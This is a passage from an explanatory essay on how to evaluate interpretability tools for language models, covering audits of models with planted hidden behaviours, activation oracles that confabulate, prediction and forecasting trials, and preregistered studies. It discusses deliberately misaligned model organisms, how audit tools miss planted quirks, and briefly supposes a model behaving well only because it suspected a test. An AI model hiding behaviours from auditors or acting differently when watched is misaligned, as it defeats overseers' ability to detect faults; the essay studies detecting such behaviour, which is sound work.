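Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. Every training document is about cakes, so the model can reduce its training error by always favouring text about cakes. When they removed the difference from the activations, all three models they tested became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training, like the kind that turns a model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. When they trained on equal amounts of unrelated text and planted material, no agent averaged above 2 on a five-point scale where 1 means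 finding nothing.

Mixing in unrelated data was an unreliable remedy. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military, in models with about a billion weights. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Mixing made activation oracles clearly less successful in two of eight comparisons, clearly more successful in two, and made little difference in the other four.

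How a model acquired its habit mattered more. Oracles identified the habit 41.1 percent of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3 percent in models trained to imitate the answers of an already trained model. Since the habits were about equally strong, the oracles must have been responding partly to something else that direct training left behind. The imitating models were trained on another model's normal style of answering, so they may have lacked the oddities of specially written training data. These are small models with trivial habits, and the gap could be different in larger models.

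Planting a behaviour in a model can also make a tool look worse than it is. Researchers call such models model organisms. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined what else the training had changed. The Pando models that gave no explanations had become worse at general conversation, and a judge could often distinguish their written reasoning from the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, which undid much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. The recovered ability may not have caused the improvement, but the correlation is a reason for caution when a tool fails on a damaged model.

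We therefore can't infer from AuditBench's success rates how often the same tools would find an unknown fault in a deployed model. The scoring is also a problem, because each planted behaviour was new to the investigator but already known to the people marking the answers. Llama 3.3 also had quirks of its own, which Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove. An agent that spotted one of these might have found something nobody knew, but it would have been marked wrong.

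### Do the descriptions add anything to the text?

Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders are attractive for this kind of work because they produce sentences an investigator can read. But a fluent sentence may be the describing model's guess about the text rather than a report on the activations. Li and colleagues found that a text-only model matched a trained describer, then investigated where the descriptions came from.

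They trained another model to reconstruct the input text from its activations, then had a language model answer the usual questions from the reconstruction. This method got 79 percent of the questions about national currencies right, which was as good as the describer. A describer could therefore succeed by recovering the input text and answering from it as any reader would.

To separate the describer's knowledge from the target model's, the team invented people with made-up favourite foods, sports and so on. When only the target model had learned about these people, the describers got every answer wrong. The team then taught the facts to the describer instead. Given activations from a model that had never encountered these people, the describer named their favourite foods correctly 45 percent of the time, reporting its own knowledge as if it came from the other model.

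*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes that training a natural-language autoencoder starts with descriptions written by another model. The autoencoder's describer can therefore learn to write plausible descriptions before it gets any reward for accuracy.

A later study, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), includes a test that an oracle can't pass by reading the text alone. It uses models that each hide a different concept, and forces them all to give the same neutral reply to a request for a hint. Because the replies are identical, an oracle that identifies the concept must have got it from the activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem in training. They had a language model cut another model's written reasoning in two and write questions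 about the second part that are hard to answer by reading the first. They then trained oracles to answer these questions from the first part's activations. Replacing an older set of training questions with these raised the oracles' score on a set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where guessing would score 0.

Bauer and colleagues also found that a poor test can make an oracle look useless. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic, one oracle got 50 percent right, the same as guessing, because it answered "No" to nearly everything. Yet its internal score for "Yes" was usually higher when "Yes" was correct, with an AUC of 0.83. In another test, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 when given a single activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The higher score beat that of the target model, which was asked the same question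 with the full text, so in this case the activations seemed to add something beyond the text.

An oracle's answers come with no measure of confidence, so an investigator also needs a way to tell when to believe them, and asking repeatedly helps. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, had oracles guess secret words that models had learned but never wrote. When the oracles answered in free text, agreement among twenty answers gave the best-calibrated confidence. In a similar task, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only when at least eight of ten attempts agreed on it. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of the cases remained.

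### Behaviours nobody planted

Oracles and SAEs have both helped agents in trials with planted behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that natural-language autoencoders also helped agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, even when the agents had no access to its training data. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested all three tools on behaviours that nobody had planted.

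Nobody knows the right explanation for a natural behaviour, so Karvonen and colleagues score predictions instead. A good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes, and researchers can check the prediction by changing the input. The name for this standard, counterfactual simulatability, comes from a 2023 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues.

They first gave each target model 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collected 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses, flagged unexpected behaviours, and wrote a yes-or-no question to identify each one. For example, a user had asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a whole number from 0 to one less than max, then adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range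 wrong in 26 of 30 responses, including one that gave it as 2 to 9.

Opus then investigated by editing the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 ways, with 30 new responses for each edit. When it renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else in the code, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The error still appeared with other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower". So Gemma seems to have relied on what the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic. A judging model reviewed each investigation, and the team kept only those whose experiments supported the explanation well.

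The team took up to four claims from each investigation. Each claim states that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The team labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more, and false if the change was 15 points or less. They dropped claims in between, because random variation could easily have made the label wrong. For example, renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so that claim was labelled true. The false claims are plausible too, because each describes an edit that the investigator had thought worth trying. After removing vague, unrepeatable and confounded cases, the team had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

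In the control setting, a predictor read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the other settings, it could also make up to five calls to one tool. The scores below are AUCs, here the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one:

| Tool | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
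| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. The tools didn't help on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Changing the number of tool calls made no difference, nor did having another AI model try to improve the prompts and settings overnight. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had also helped develop natural-language autoencoders. Dellsén worries that researchers are motivated to find data that fit their own hypotheses, but that motive would have pushed these four towards finding that the tools helped.

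The predictors did rely on the tools. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma used "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different function. Without a tool, the predictor noticed this and correctly leaned towards predicting that changing the default would matter. With the autoencoder, it read descriptions about famous streamers, concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity, and switched to the wrong answer.

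This example is fairly typical. In the tools' outputs, the team nearly always found mentions of both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. They found an explicit statement of the cause in the autoencoder's output for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but added almost nothing to what the predictor could get from the conversation. When the outputs didn't mention a link, the predictor tended to predict that there wasn't one. With the autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 percent on true ones.

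The predictors could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let them edit the prompt, because that would have given them the answer, or change the activations, because that would nearly have done so. The trial therefore didn't test patching or ablation. It also leaves open whether the causes can be read from activations at all. Finding them might require better tools or the network's weights.

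The researchers acknowledge that anyone with access to the model could run the edits instead of predicting their results. They intend the trial as a stand-in for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test but didn't say so. Nobody knows how closely the two kinds of question are related. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them.

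These tools are arguably meant for suggesting explanations, which is a different task from judging a ready-made one. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested whether models could suggest explanations without the tool, using four that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found with their autoencoder. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two Claude models whose training data predated the autoencoder paper, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The original cases had lacked this control. The comparison slightly favours the Claude models, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, and listing possible causes doesn't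 establish which is right. But the result does weaken the claim that the tool was needed to think of the explanations.

### Why the two kinds of trial disagree

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to where the evidence lies. When a model has learned to hide a secret word, the word is often active at the start of its reply even though it never appears in the conversation, so an investigator can succeed by looking for a word that doesn't belong. The names "max" and "min", by contrast, are already in the prompt. A tool that reports them is correct but unhelpful, and it adds almost no information by Zhong and colleagues' formula.

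The trials also set different tasks. AuditBench's agent has to find one behaviour among everything a model might do, so even a vague hint about government regulation can save it a long search. The predictor in the newer trial only has to judge whether a specific hypothesis is true. The newer trial also has a much stronger control, because Opus 4.8 reading a whole conversation has an easier time without a tool than Haiku 4.5 deciding what to ask.

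Pando combines features of both. Its models were narrowly trained on a planted rule, which should have left traces. But the prompt listed the relevant facts, and the investigator had to work out which ones affected the decision. SAEs and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit there either, although damage from the training may have made the logit lens less effective. This suggests that the task matters at least as much as whether someone planted the behaviour.

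The tools that helped in Pando were the gradient methods, which estimate how the output would change if the input changed. That is close to what the predictor needed to know about Gemma, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't test gradients. It isn't obvious whether a read-only rule should allow gradient methods, since a gradient estimates the effect of an edit without making one.

A trial could separate these explanations by giving investigators both tasks on the same models. In the refund example, the colleague could plant the habit directly in one chatbot and have a second learn it by imitating the first one's answers. Investigators would say what each chatbot does wrong, then predict which changes to a message would stop it. If the anger scores help only with the directly trained chatbot, they probably reflect traces of the planting. If they help people find the habit in both chatbots but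 not predict what would stop it, the difference between the tasks is the better explanation.

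## Forecasting: predicting behaviour on inputs not yet examined

In the trial by Karvonen and colleagues, the predictors judged explanations that someone else had proposed. In a forecasting test, researchers form their own claim about a network from one body of data, work out what it implies about inputs of a different kind, and only then look at what the network does with them. Astronomers searched for Neptune in the same way, using irregularities in Uranus's orbit to calculate where the planet should be before they looked for it.

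The new inputs should differ in kind from those used to form the claim, because more of the same would mostly repeat the patterns it was built on. They should also be inputs for which rival claims lead to different predictions. Both conditions are hard to meet with a large language model, which has been trained on large amounts of almost every kind of text, but easier to meet with small networks trained on artificial data.

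### Brackets that fit two rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules fitted the training strings. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires the brackets to pair up properly, so that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from the left.

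Every training string satisfied both rules, like `(())`, or neither, like `))`, so a network could label them all correctly with either rule. The unfamiliar strings, like `))((`, had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but broke the nesting rule. A network that counts brackets should label these strings true, and one that checks nesting should label them false.

The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The researchers trained 15 networks for each combination, varying the random starting weights and the order of the data. All 270 labelled at least 99 percent of familiar strings correctly, but their labels for 1,000 unfamiliar strings varied widely. Sixty-six networks labelled every unfamiliar string true, and 28 labelled at least 90 percent of them false. Another 18, all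 with one layer, labelled a string true if it started with an opening bracket, a rule that nobody had expected.

Li and colleagues used a network's attention on familiar strings to forecast which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much information it takes from that token. The researchers examined the weights at the end of each string, where the network gives its answer. In the familiar string `())))(`, the number of opened brackets minus the number of closed ones runs 1, 0, −1, −2, −3, −2, so the last four positions violate the nesting rule. They called a head hierarchical if it gave all the violating positions more attention than the others, or all of them less, on at least 80 percent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. They expected a network with such a head to follow the nesting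 rule on unfamiliar strings.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head called most of the unfamiliar strings false, as predicted. But the forecast missed about a third of the networks that behaved this way. These misses are not very surprising, since earlier work had proved that a transformer can check nesting with almost even attention.

Li and colleagues also compared the heads with two other forecasts. One used five simple statistics about attention, such as the largest weight, and the other used only the training settings: depth, number of heads and weight decay. They fitted these two forecasts on some of the networks and tested all three on the rest. The scores are AUCs for picking out the networks that follow the nesting rule:

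| Forecast based on | Networks held out at random | All networks with one depth and weight decay held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The best forecast in the first column used no information from inside the network. Someone who knows how a network was trained, and has seen how others with the same settings behave, would predict its behaviour better from that than from its attention heads.

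A forecast from settings alone was bound to score close to 0.5 in the second column, which helps explain the apparent reversal there. Each held-out group consisted of 30 networks with the same depth and weight decay, so only the number of heads still differed. Li and colleagues had already found that this made no significant difference to which rule a network followed. The column does show that attention patterns can distinguish networks with the same depth and weight decay.

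A second experiment supports this. It used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions and differ essentially only in their random seeds. A model could succeed in training by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front, but the two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Some models had an attention head that focused mainly on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. Whether a model had such a head predicted which rule it would follow, with an AUC of 0.76.

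Li and colleagues don't say that they defined a hierarchical head before seeing how the networks behaved, so they may have chosen the definition partly because it worked. But the definition follows closely from the nesting rule and leaves little to adjust. In the English experiment, they also tried a wide range of thresholds for what counts as a hierarchical head, and at every threshold, models with such a head followed the main-verb rule more often than models without one.

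### A sign or a mechanism?

A pattern can forecast a behaviour without helping to produce it. To check for this, Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket networks spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. If the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, the networks should then follow the rule less often.

This happened in networks with one type of hierarchical head, which always gives more attention to violating positions. A more common type, called sign-matching, attends to violating positions if the string ends with more brackets closed than opened, and to the other positions if it doesn't. Flattening the attention in networks with sign-matching heads had the opposite effect, making the networks follow the nesting rule *more* often. These heads had been suppressing the rule, even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it.

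That result depends on how one classifies the heads. The researchers found the suppression when they classified heads by their attention on the unfamiliar strings. When they instead used attention on familiar strings, as in the forecast, flattening attention tended to reduce nesting for both types. The two classifications differ partly because a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings switch to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. So the suppressing heads are a good sign of the nesting rule, but identifying them requires running the network on the strings whose labels one wants to forecast.

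In the English experiment, removing the relevant heads changed how often the models followed the main-verb rule by less than one percentage point on average, so the pattern there seems to indicate the behaviour without causing it.

Li and colleagues accept this. They compare their approach to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers without knowing how the two are connected, and they argue that forecasting is a worthwhile goal in itself. They found that, among networks trained in a certain way, those with hierarchical attention usually follow the nesting rule. This is a genuine finding, since it could easily have turned out otherwise. But it supports only the weakest of the four claims from the first section, that the network contains the information. It doesn't establish that any particular head uses that information to check nesting.

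A reliable sign may be enough for someone who only wants a forecast, but a sign with no known cause can stop working when the training changes, and nobody would know in advance which changes matter. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others whose results favour relying on mechanisms. In that study, features that affected a model's output on familiar data predicted its errors on unfamiliar data better than features that didn't. Li and colleagues also needed many networks to learn that their sign was reliable. A researcher studying one deployed chatbot would instead have to make many forecasts about that model.

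Their ablations also suggest that a component that seems unimportant in intervention experiments on ordinary text may matter a good deal on other inputs. Flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

### What earlier forecasts were built from

Researchers have used interpretability to anticipate strange behaviour before. To judge these cases, we need to know what evidence each claim was based on and what evidence remained to test it.

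An activation atlas is a map of the visual patterns an image classifier has learned, based on which neurons are commonly active together. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses one to explain why adding a picture of a baseball can change a classifier's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". According to MacSurfer's *Shark or Baseball?*, the researchers were browsing the images associated with whales and sharks when they noticed that one, perhaps of a shark's jaws, looked like a baseball.

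On that account, the idea came from the map, and the map was built without using the classifier's output for a whale with a baseball, so that output is use-novel. It would also have been hard to guess from watching the classifier label ordinary photographs. It is good evidence that the classifier treats something like stitching or teeth as a mark of a shark, but it is little evidence that the rest of the map is right.

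CLIP is an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some of its neurons respond to the same concept whether it appears as a photograph, a symbol or a written word. This suggests that writing on an object could change how CLIP classifies it. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note saying "iPod", and a poodle as a piggy bank because someone had added dollar signs.

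The poodle error is better evidence for the neurons than the apple error. CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, so a person who knew only that might have guessed that a written label would mislead it. Few people would expect it to mistake a poodle for a piggy bank, though, without knowing that dollar signs activated a neuron the researchers had already linked to finance. CLIP had to choose from a list of labels, and people later reduced these errors considerably by rewording the labels. The errors therefore don't show that CLIP fails to register the apple.

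A third forecast came from the giving task in the section on interventions. The researchers who first traced its circuit in GPT-2 Small concluded that the model finds the right name partly by detecting which name has already appeared twice and avoiding it. They predicted that mentioning the *other* name an extra time would confuse the model, and in many sentences it did. They had worked out the circuit from sentences without the extra mention, so this was a new kind of input. The forecast was risky because someone who thought the model understood who was giving what to whom would expect an extra mention to make little difference.

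Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model tracks the length of a line in order to break it at the right point. Li and colleagues report that Gurnee's team inspected the model's attention patterns, proposed a specific way in which the model would fail, and used it to construct a "visual illusion" that confirmed their account. This forecast followed from a claim about what causes the behaviour, so its success supports more than the success of a forecast based only on a sign of the behaviour would.

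All four are impressive, but it is hard to say how strongly they support the methods. A team that tries thirty unusual stickers on a photograph will probably find one that changes the label, even without an atlas. To judge the result, a reader needs to know how many ideas the team tried and how often someone without the tool would have thought of one that worked.

Some researchers have tested forecasts systematically, with less encouraging results. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, discuss two experiments that tested whether saliency maps helped people predict a network's output. In the first, from 2017, the maps didn't improve predictions of how a network would answer questions about pictures. In the later one, they helped only slightly with predicting a network's output for new images.

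### Writing the forecast down first

Preregistration addresses unreported failures. Researchers record their predictions and criteria for success before they look at the relevant data, and then report every result. Several interpretability researchers did this in 2026, and their failed predictions are at least as informative as their successful ones.

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied a common mathematical error in which a language model writes a minus instead of a plus, or the reverse, but does the rest of the calculation correctly. In five open models, they identified the late layers that seemed to write the sign. They defined a direction that separates minus from plus and tested whether subtracting it would change the sign. For each model, they saved six predictions with numerical pass marks in a dated public record before scoring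 the held-out problems. They withdrew one pass mark before taking any measurements, and 23 of the remaining 29 predictions passed.

The most interesting prediction was that subtracting the direction would mostly fail on Microsoft's Phi-4, changing no more than 10 percent of its errors, even though they were the most clearly located among the five models. It changed 6 of 145, or 4.1 percent. The subtraction reduced Phi-4's preference for the wrong sign by 8 points on average, but the typical preference was about 18 points, so the answer rarely changed. This reduction makes it unlikely that the prediction held only because the tool was broken.

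Four of the six misses came from Google's Gemma 3. The team had committed to testing layers 55 and 58, but layers 58 and 60 had the strongest effect on the held-out data. They scored the original layers anyway and recorded four narrow misses. The main part of the paper uses layers 58 and 60, so its Gemma results depend on a choice made with the held-out data. One of the 23 passes came from an experiment that the team added after the plan and labelled exploratory. The held-out problems were the same types of determinant and integral that the team had used to choose the layers, so the forecasts show that the findings were not accidents of the first sample, but they are only weakly novel.

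Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied small language models that learn a rule during training and then lose it. One model learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he". It was right 94 percent of the time after 925 training steps, but almost always wrong by the end of training. Of the paper's 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored.

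Their most successful forecasts came from counting how often the training text supported each rule, not from examining the inside of the network. They used these counts to predict which rules would survive, and all four predictions for the main experiment passed. Both of their predictions about how much support a rule needs failed. They also predicted that adding supporting sentences would restore a lost rule, but it didn't, even at three times the density that had preserved the rule in another set of texts. Their main measure of mechanism compares the probabilities of "she" and "he", which are outputs, and their analysis of individual attention heads was exploratory.

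Li and Sreedhar left 8 predictions unscored under a rule they had set in advance, which voided a test if a measure failed a basic check or if an edit to the training text damaged unrelated abilities. The success rate is 65 percent (22 of 34) without these predictions and 52 percent (22 of 42) if they are counted as failures. Without a rule made in advance, a researcher could easily void the disappointing tests.

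Passing a test is not evidence for an account if the test can't be failed. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four pass marks for a complete account of a two-layer transformer trained on brackets. One required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing each component. The first method of prediction gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five networks. McCann replaced it with a method whose predictions must equal the measured effects, apart from rounding, and the correlations rose above 0.9995. McCann calls this pass tautological. The account also met two of the other marks automatically, but it missed the only one that really tested it, with an error 1.74 times the limit.

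McCann then applied the account to networks trained from other seeds, a harder test, and it failed, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. McCann suggested that the networks learn the same features but store them in rotated versions of the same space. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed another's activations worse than guessing their average would, but once McCann had fitted a rotation between the two, it worked almost as well as on its own network. The same was true of nine separately trained Pythia models. Each pair of networks needs its own fitted rotation, so some of this success is accommodation. But a rotation can't stretch or bend the space, so none would have worked if the networks had organised their features differently. The new hypothesis led to a result beyond the failure it was meant to explain, which is Lakatos's test of progress.

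### The case for falsifiable claims

Many interpretability claims are too vague to forecast anything. Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve one in stages, starting with "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" could mean almost anything. The claim that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since some would probably exist by chance. Their strongest version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also states the result to expect if the network instead represents curves across many neurons.

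In their position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (May 2026), Lee, Liu and colleagues ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and chooses the masculine form. Suppose that every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron that leads to the masculine form. The neuron might respond to the profession or to the person's sex. These two readings agree on all the training text, as the counting and nesting rules do on familiar strings, but they lead to different predictions for a sentence about a woman doctor.

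Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. They rate attention patterns as failing all three, including prediction. That seems too harsh, because attention patterns did predict behaviour in the bracket experiment, though only with a precise definition of the pattern and many networks to check it on.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turn several standards from the philosophy of science into formulas. If E is an explanation, its accuracy is the probability it gives to the data it was fitted to, and its fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that were not available when someone proposed it. They also want explanations to be hard to vary, so that no small change would increase

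log(accuracy of E) − k(E)

Here k measures the complexity of the explanation. The formula closely resembles the Akaike score, which counts adjustable parameters, but an explanation in English has none. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measures such as the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation, though no general procedure can calculate that length.

Their definition of fruitfulness also leaves out data that people already knew but didn't use, which is the mistake that Mercury's orbit exposed. They do recognise that new data can be more or less demanding. A footnote distinguishes data that researchers might just as well have collected earlier from data they look for because the explanation suggests where it might fail.

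Someone could object that it is too early to demand forecasts, because interpretability is a young field and researchers may need years of exploration before they know which questions to ask. Nobody could have predicted the effect of the baseball before browsing the atlas. Li and colleagues found the 18 networks with the first-bracket rule by plotting the results and noticing an unexpected cluster. If journals accepted only preregistered forecasts, researchers might stick to safe questions about things they already understand.

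Leavitt and Morcos accept much of this objection. They call intuition "an indispensable first step" and suggest using interpretability tools to find hypotheses that other methods can then test. The objection is a good reason to publish exploratory work, but it isn't evidence for the patterns that exploration finds. Researchers can explore freely on one set of data, provided they keep another set for the forecast and say which results came from which.

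### Forecasting the chatbot's apologies

The researcher studying angry users could run such a test with fairly modest resources. Suppose they claim that the anger direction at layer 12 determines whether the chatbot apologises. As before, the numbers are invented.

The researcher uses the 400 original messages to set the direction. Another 200 from the same chatbot are for exploration, so the researcher can read the replies, try different thresholds and abandon ideas that don't work. The test uses 100 complaint letters to an airline. A colleague collects them, and the researcher doesn't read them until the claim is fixed.

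The researcher then saves a dated file with the direction, the layer, a threshold of 5 and this prediction: "The chatbot will apologise if a letter scores above 5, and otherwise it won't." The file also defines what counts as an apology. The colleague will generate ten replies to each letter, and the chatbot counts as apologising if at least six contain an apology. The person who judges the replies won't know anyone's forecast.

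The researcher also needs a rival forecaster who has no information from inside the network. If the chatbot apologises to 85 of the 100 customers, someone who always forecasts an apology will be right 85 times. A better rival is an experienced support worker who reads the 600 earlier messages and the chatbot's replies, then reads the 100 letters and makes a forecast for each. A strong language model could do the same job.

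The researcher runs the letters through the model only as far as layer 12, which gives the scores without producing any replies, and saves both sets of forecasts in the file. Suppose the two forecasters agree about 60 letters and disagree about 40. Some of the 40 are icily polite letters that the support worker thought were calm but that scored high. Others are long comic rants that the worker thought were angry but that scored low.

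Only these 40 letters can show which forecaster is better, because exactly one forecaster is right about each. If the two are equally good, the researcher's score on the 40 should look like the number of heads in 40 coin tosses. The pass mark in the file is the lowest score that the researcher would have less than a 2.5 percent chance of reaching by luck. For 40 letters, that is 27, and the chance of scoring at least that by luck is 1.9 percent. The researcher will pass about 90 percent of the time if the direction is right about 75 percent of such letters, but only about 20 percent of the time if it is right about 60 percent.

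| Researcher's score on the 40 letters | What it would show |
|---|---|
| 30 | The direction carries information about the chatbot's replies to a new kind of customer, and a careful reader of the letters missed it. |
| 22 | The scores have not been shown to add anything to reading the letters, though they might have a small advantage. |
| 11 | The claim is wrong about these letters, and the support worker understands the chatbot better. |

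The 60 letters on which the forecasters agree also matter. If both forecasters are wrong about most of them, the chatbot is treating airline customers differently from its usual customers, and a good score on the other 40 letters would need closer examination.

Even a score of 30 would not show whether the direction represents anger or only triggers apologies. The researcher can prepare for this by adding a second forecast to the file, about how the chatbot's summaries for support staff will describe the writers of high-scoring letters. To test the refund explanation as well, the colleague should include many calm refund requests and many furious letters about missed connections.

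After a score of 11, the researcher might notice that most of the errors involve formal letters and decide that these need a higher threshold. To test that, the researcher would have to save a new file and ask the colleague for another 100 letters, perhaps from a housing office this time.

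## Case reports: findings nobody had specified beforehand

In the airline test, the researcher started with a claim about anger and then looked for evidence. But in some of the best-known interpretability results, researchers searched a network without naming a concept first and found one they hadn't thought of. An unexpected finding can still be wrong, so the fact that researchers weren't looking for it isn't enough to make it a discovery.

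### When the concept is the answer

Peng and colleagues use this difference to explain the mixed record of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They argue that SAEs tend to do worse than simpler methods when the concept is part of the question, as in "Which of these texts mention dogs?", but are especially useful when the concept is the answer, as in "What do people click on in a headline?"

SAEs have been tested extensively on concepts specified beforehand. Kantamneni and others (2025) put together 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B and another on the units of an SAE for the same model. The SAE classifiers did no better, even when the labelled examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong. Wu and others (2025, not the reply to Makelov)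 generated texts with and without each of 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting also beat the SAE at making a model talk about a chosen concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

Peng and colleagues think the detection results make sense. An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so its units carry less information than the activations do. Someone who already has labels for a concept has little reason to use the SAE.

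Movva and others (2025) wanted to know what makes news headlines popular and what distinguishes the two parties' speeches in Congress, without specifying candidate concepts beforehand. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on lists of numbers that each represent a whole text, picked the units that best predicted a headline's popularity or a speaker's party, and had a language model describe those units. Each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention X get more engagement". This method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

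The two bodies of evidence are hard to compare. The 113 tasks had right answers, so an SAE could plainly fail. Nobody has a complete list of what makes headlines popular, so the headline study can show that one method suggests more than another, but not how much they all miss. Movva is also a co-author of the position paper. Still, the distinction is reasonable, and Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs are useless for given concepts. They cite several newer studies in which SAEs did fairly well with such concepts.

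### Does not knowing make a finding new?

With an SAE, the researcher doesn't have to choose a contrast such as angry against calm, but still chooses the texts. A language model labels the units, and if a unit tracks a pattern that English has no short phrase for, the label will probably be the nearest familiar phrase. The researcher then keeps the units that predict clicks. Because the clicks were used to select the units, just as the fringes were used to set the wavelength of sodium light, the link between those units and those clicks is poor evidence for the hypothesis.

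Peng and colleagues have a good answer to the worry about labels. Once someone suggests that headlines about protests do well, anyone can mark which headlines mention protests and compare the clicks, without using the SAE. If the unit was unreliable or the label was wrong, the comparison will probably reveal it.

Marking headlines by hand protects against chance only if the headlines are new. If protest headlines happened to do well in the original sample, marking the same headlines would just reproduce the coincidence. One unit in the SAE trained on speeches responded to people named Katie or Kathryn. If it had predicted a speaker's party, the most likely explanation would be a few speeches about the same person, and testing it on speeches from another year would soon show whether the pattern held.

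Marking texts also tests only claims about texts, so evidence that a language model uses a concept to write its next line has to come from the model.

### The rabbit at the end of the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, writing most of the line before choosing a last word that rhymed and made sense, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line to lead up to it.

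Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the team had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that replaces some of the network's internal blocks with an approximate copy built from 30 million features. With it they drew an attribution graph, which traces an output back through the features that contributed to it. Tracing back from "rabbit", they expected to find one path for rhyme and another for meaning, joining at the end of the line. Instead, important features were active on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" led to features for "rabbit" and "habit".

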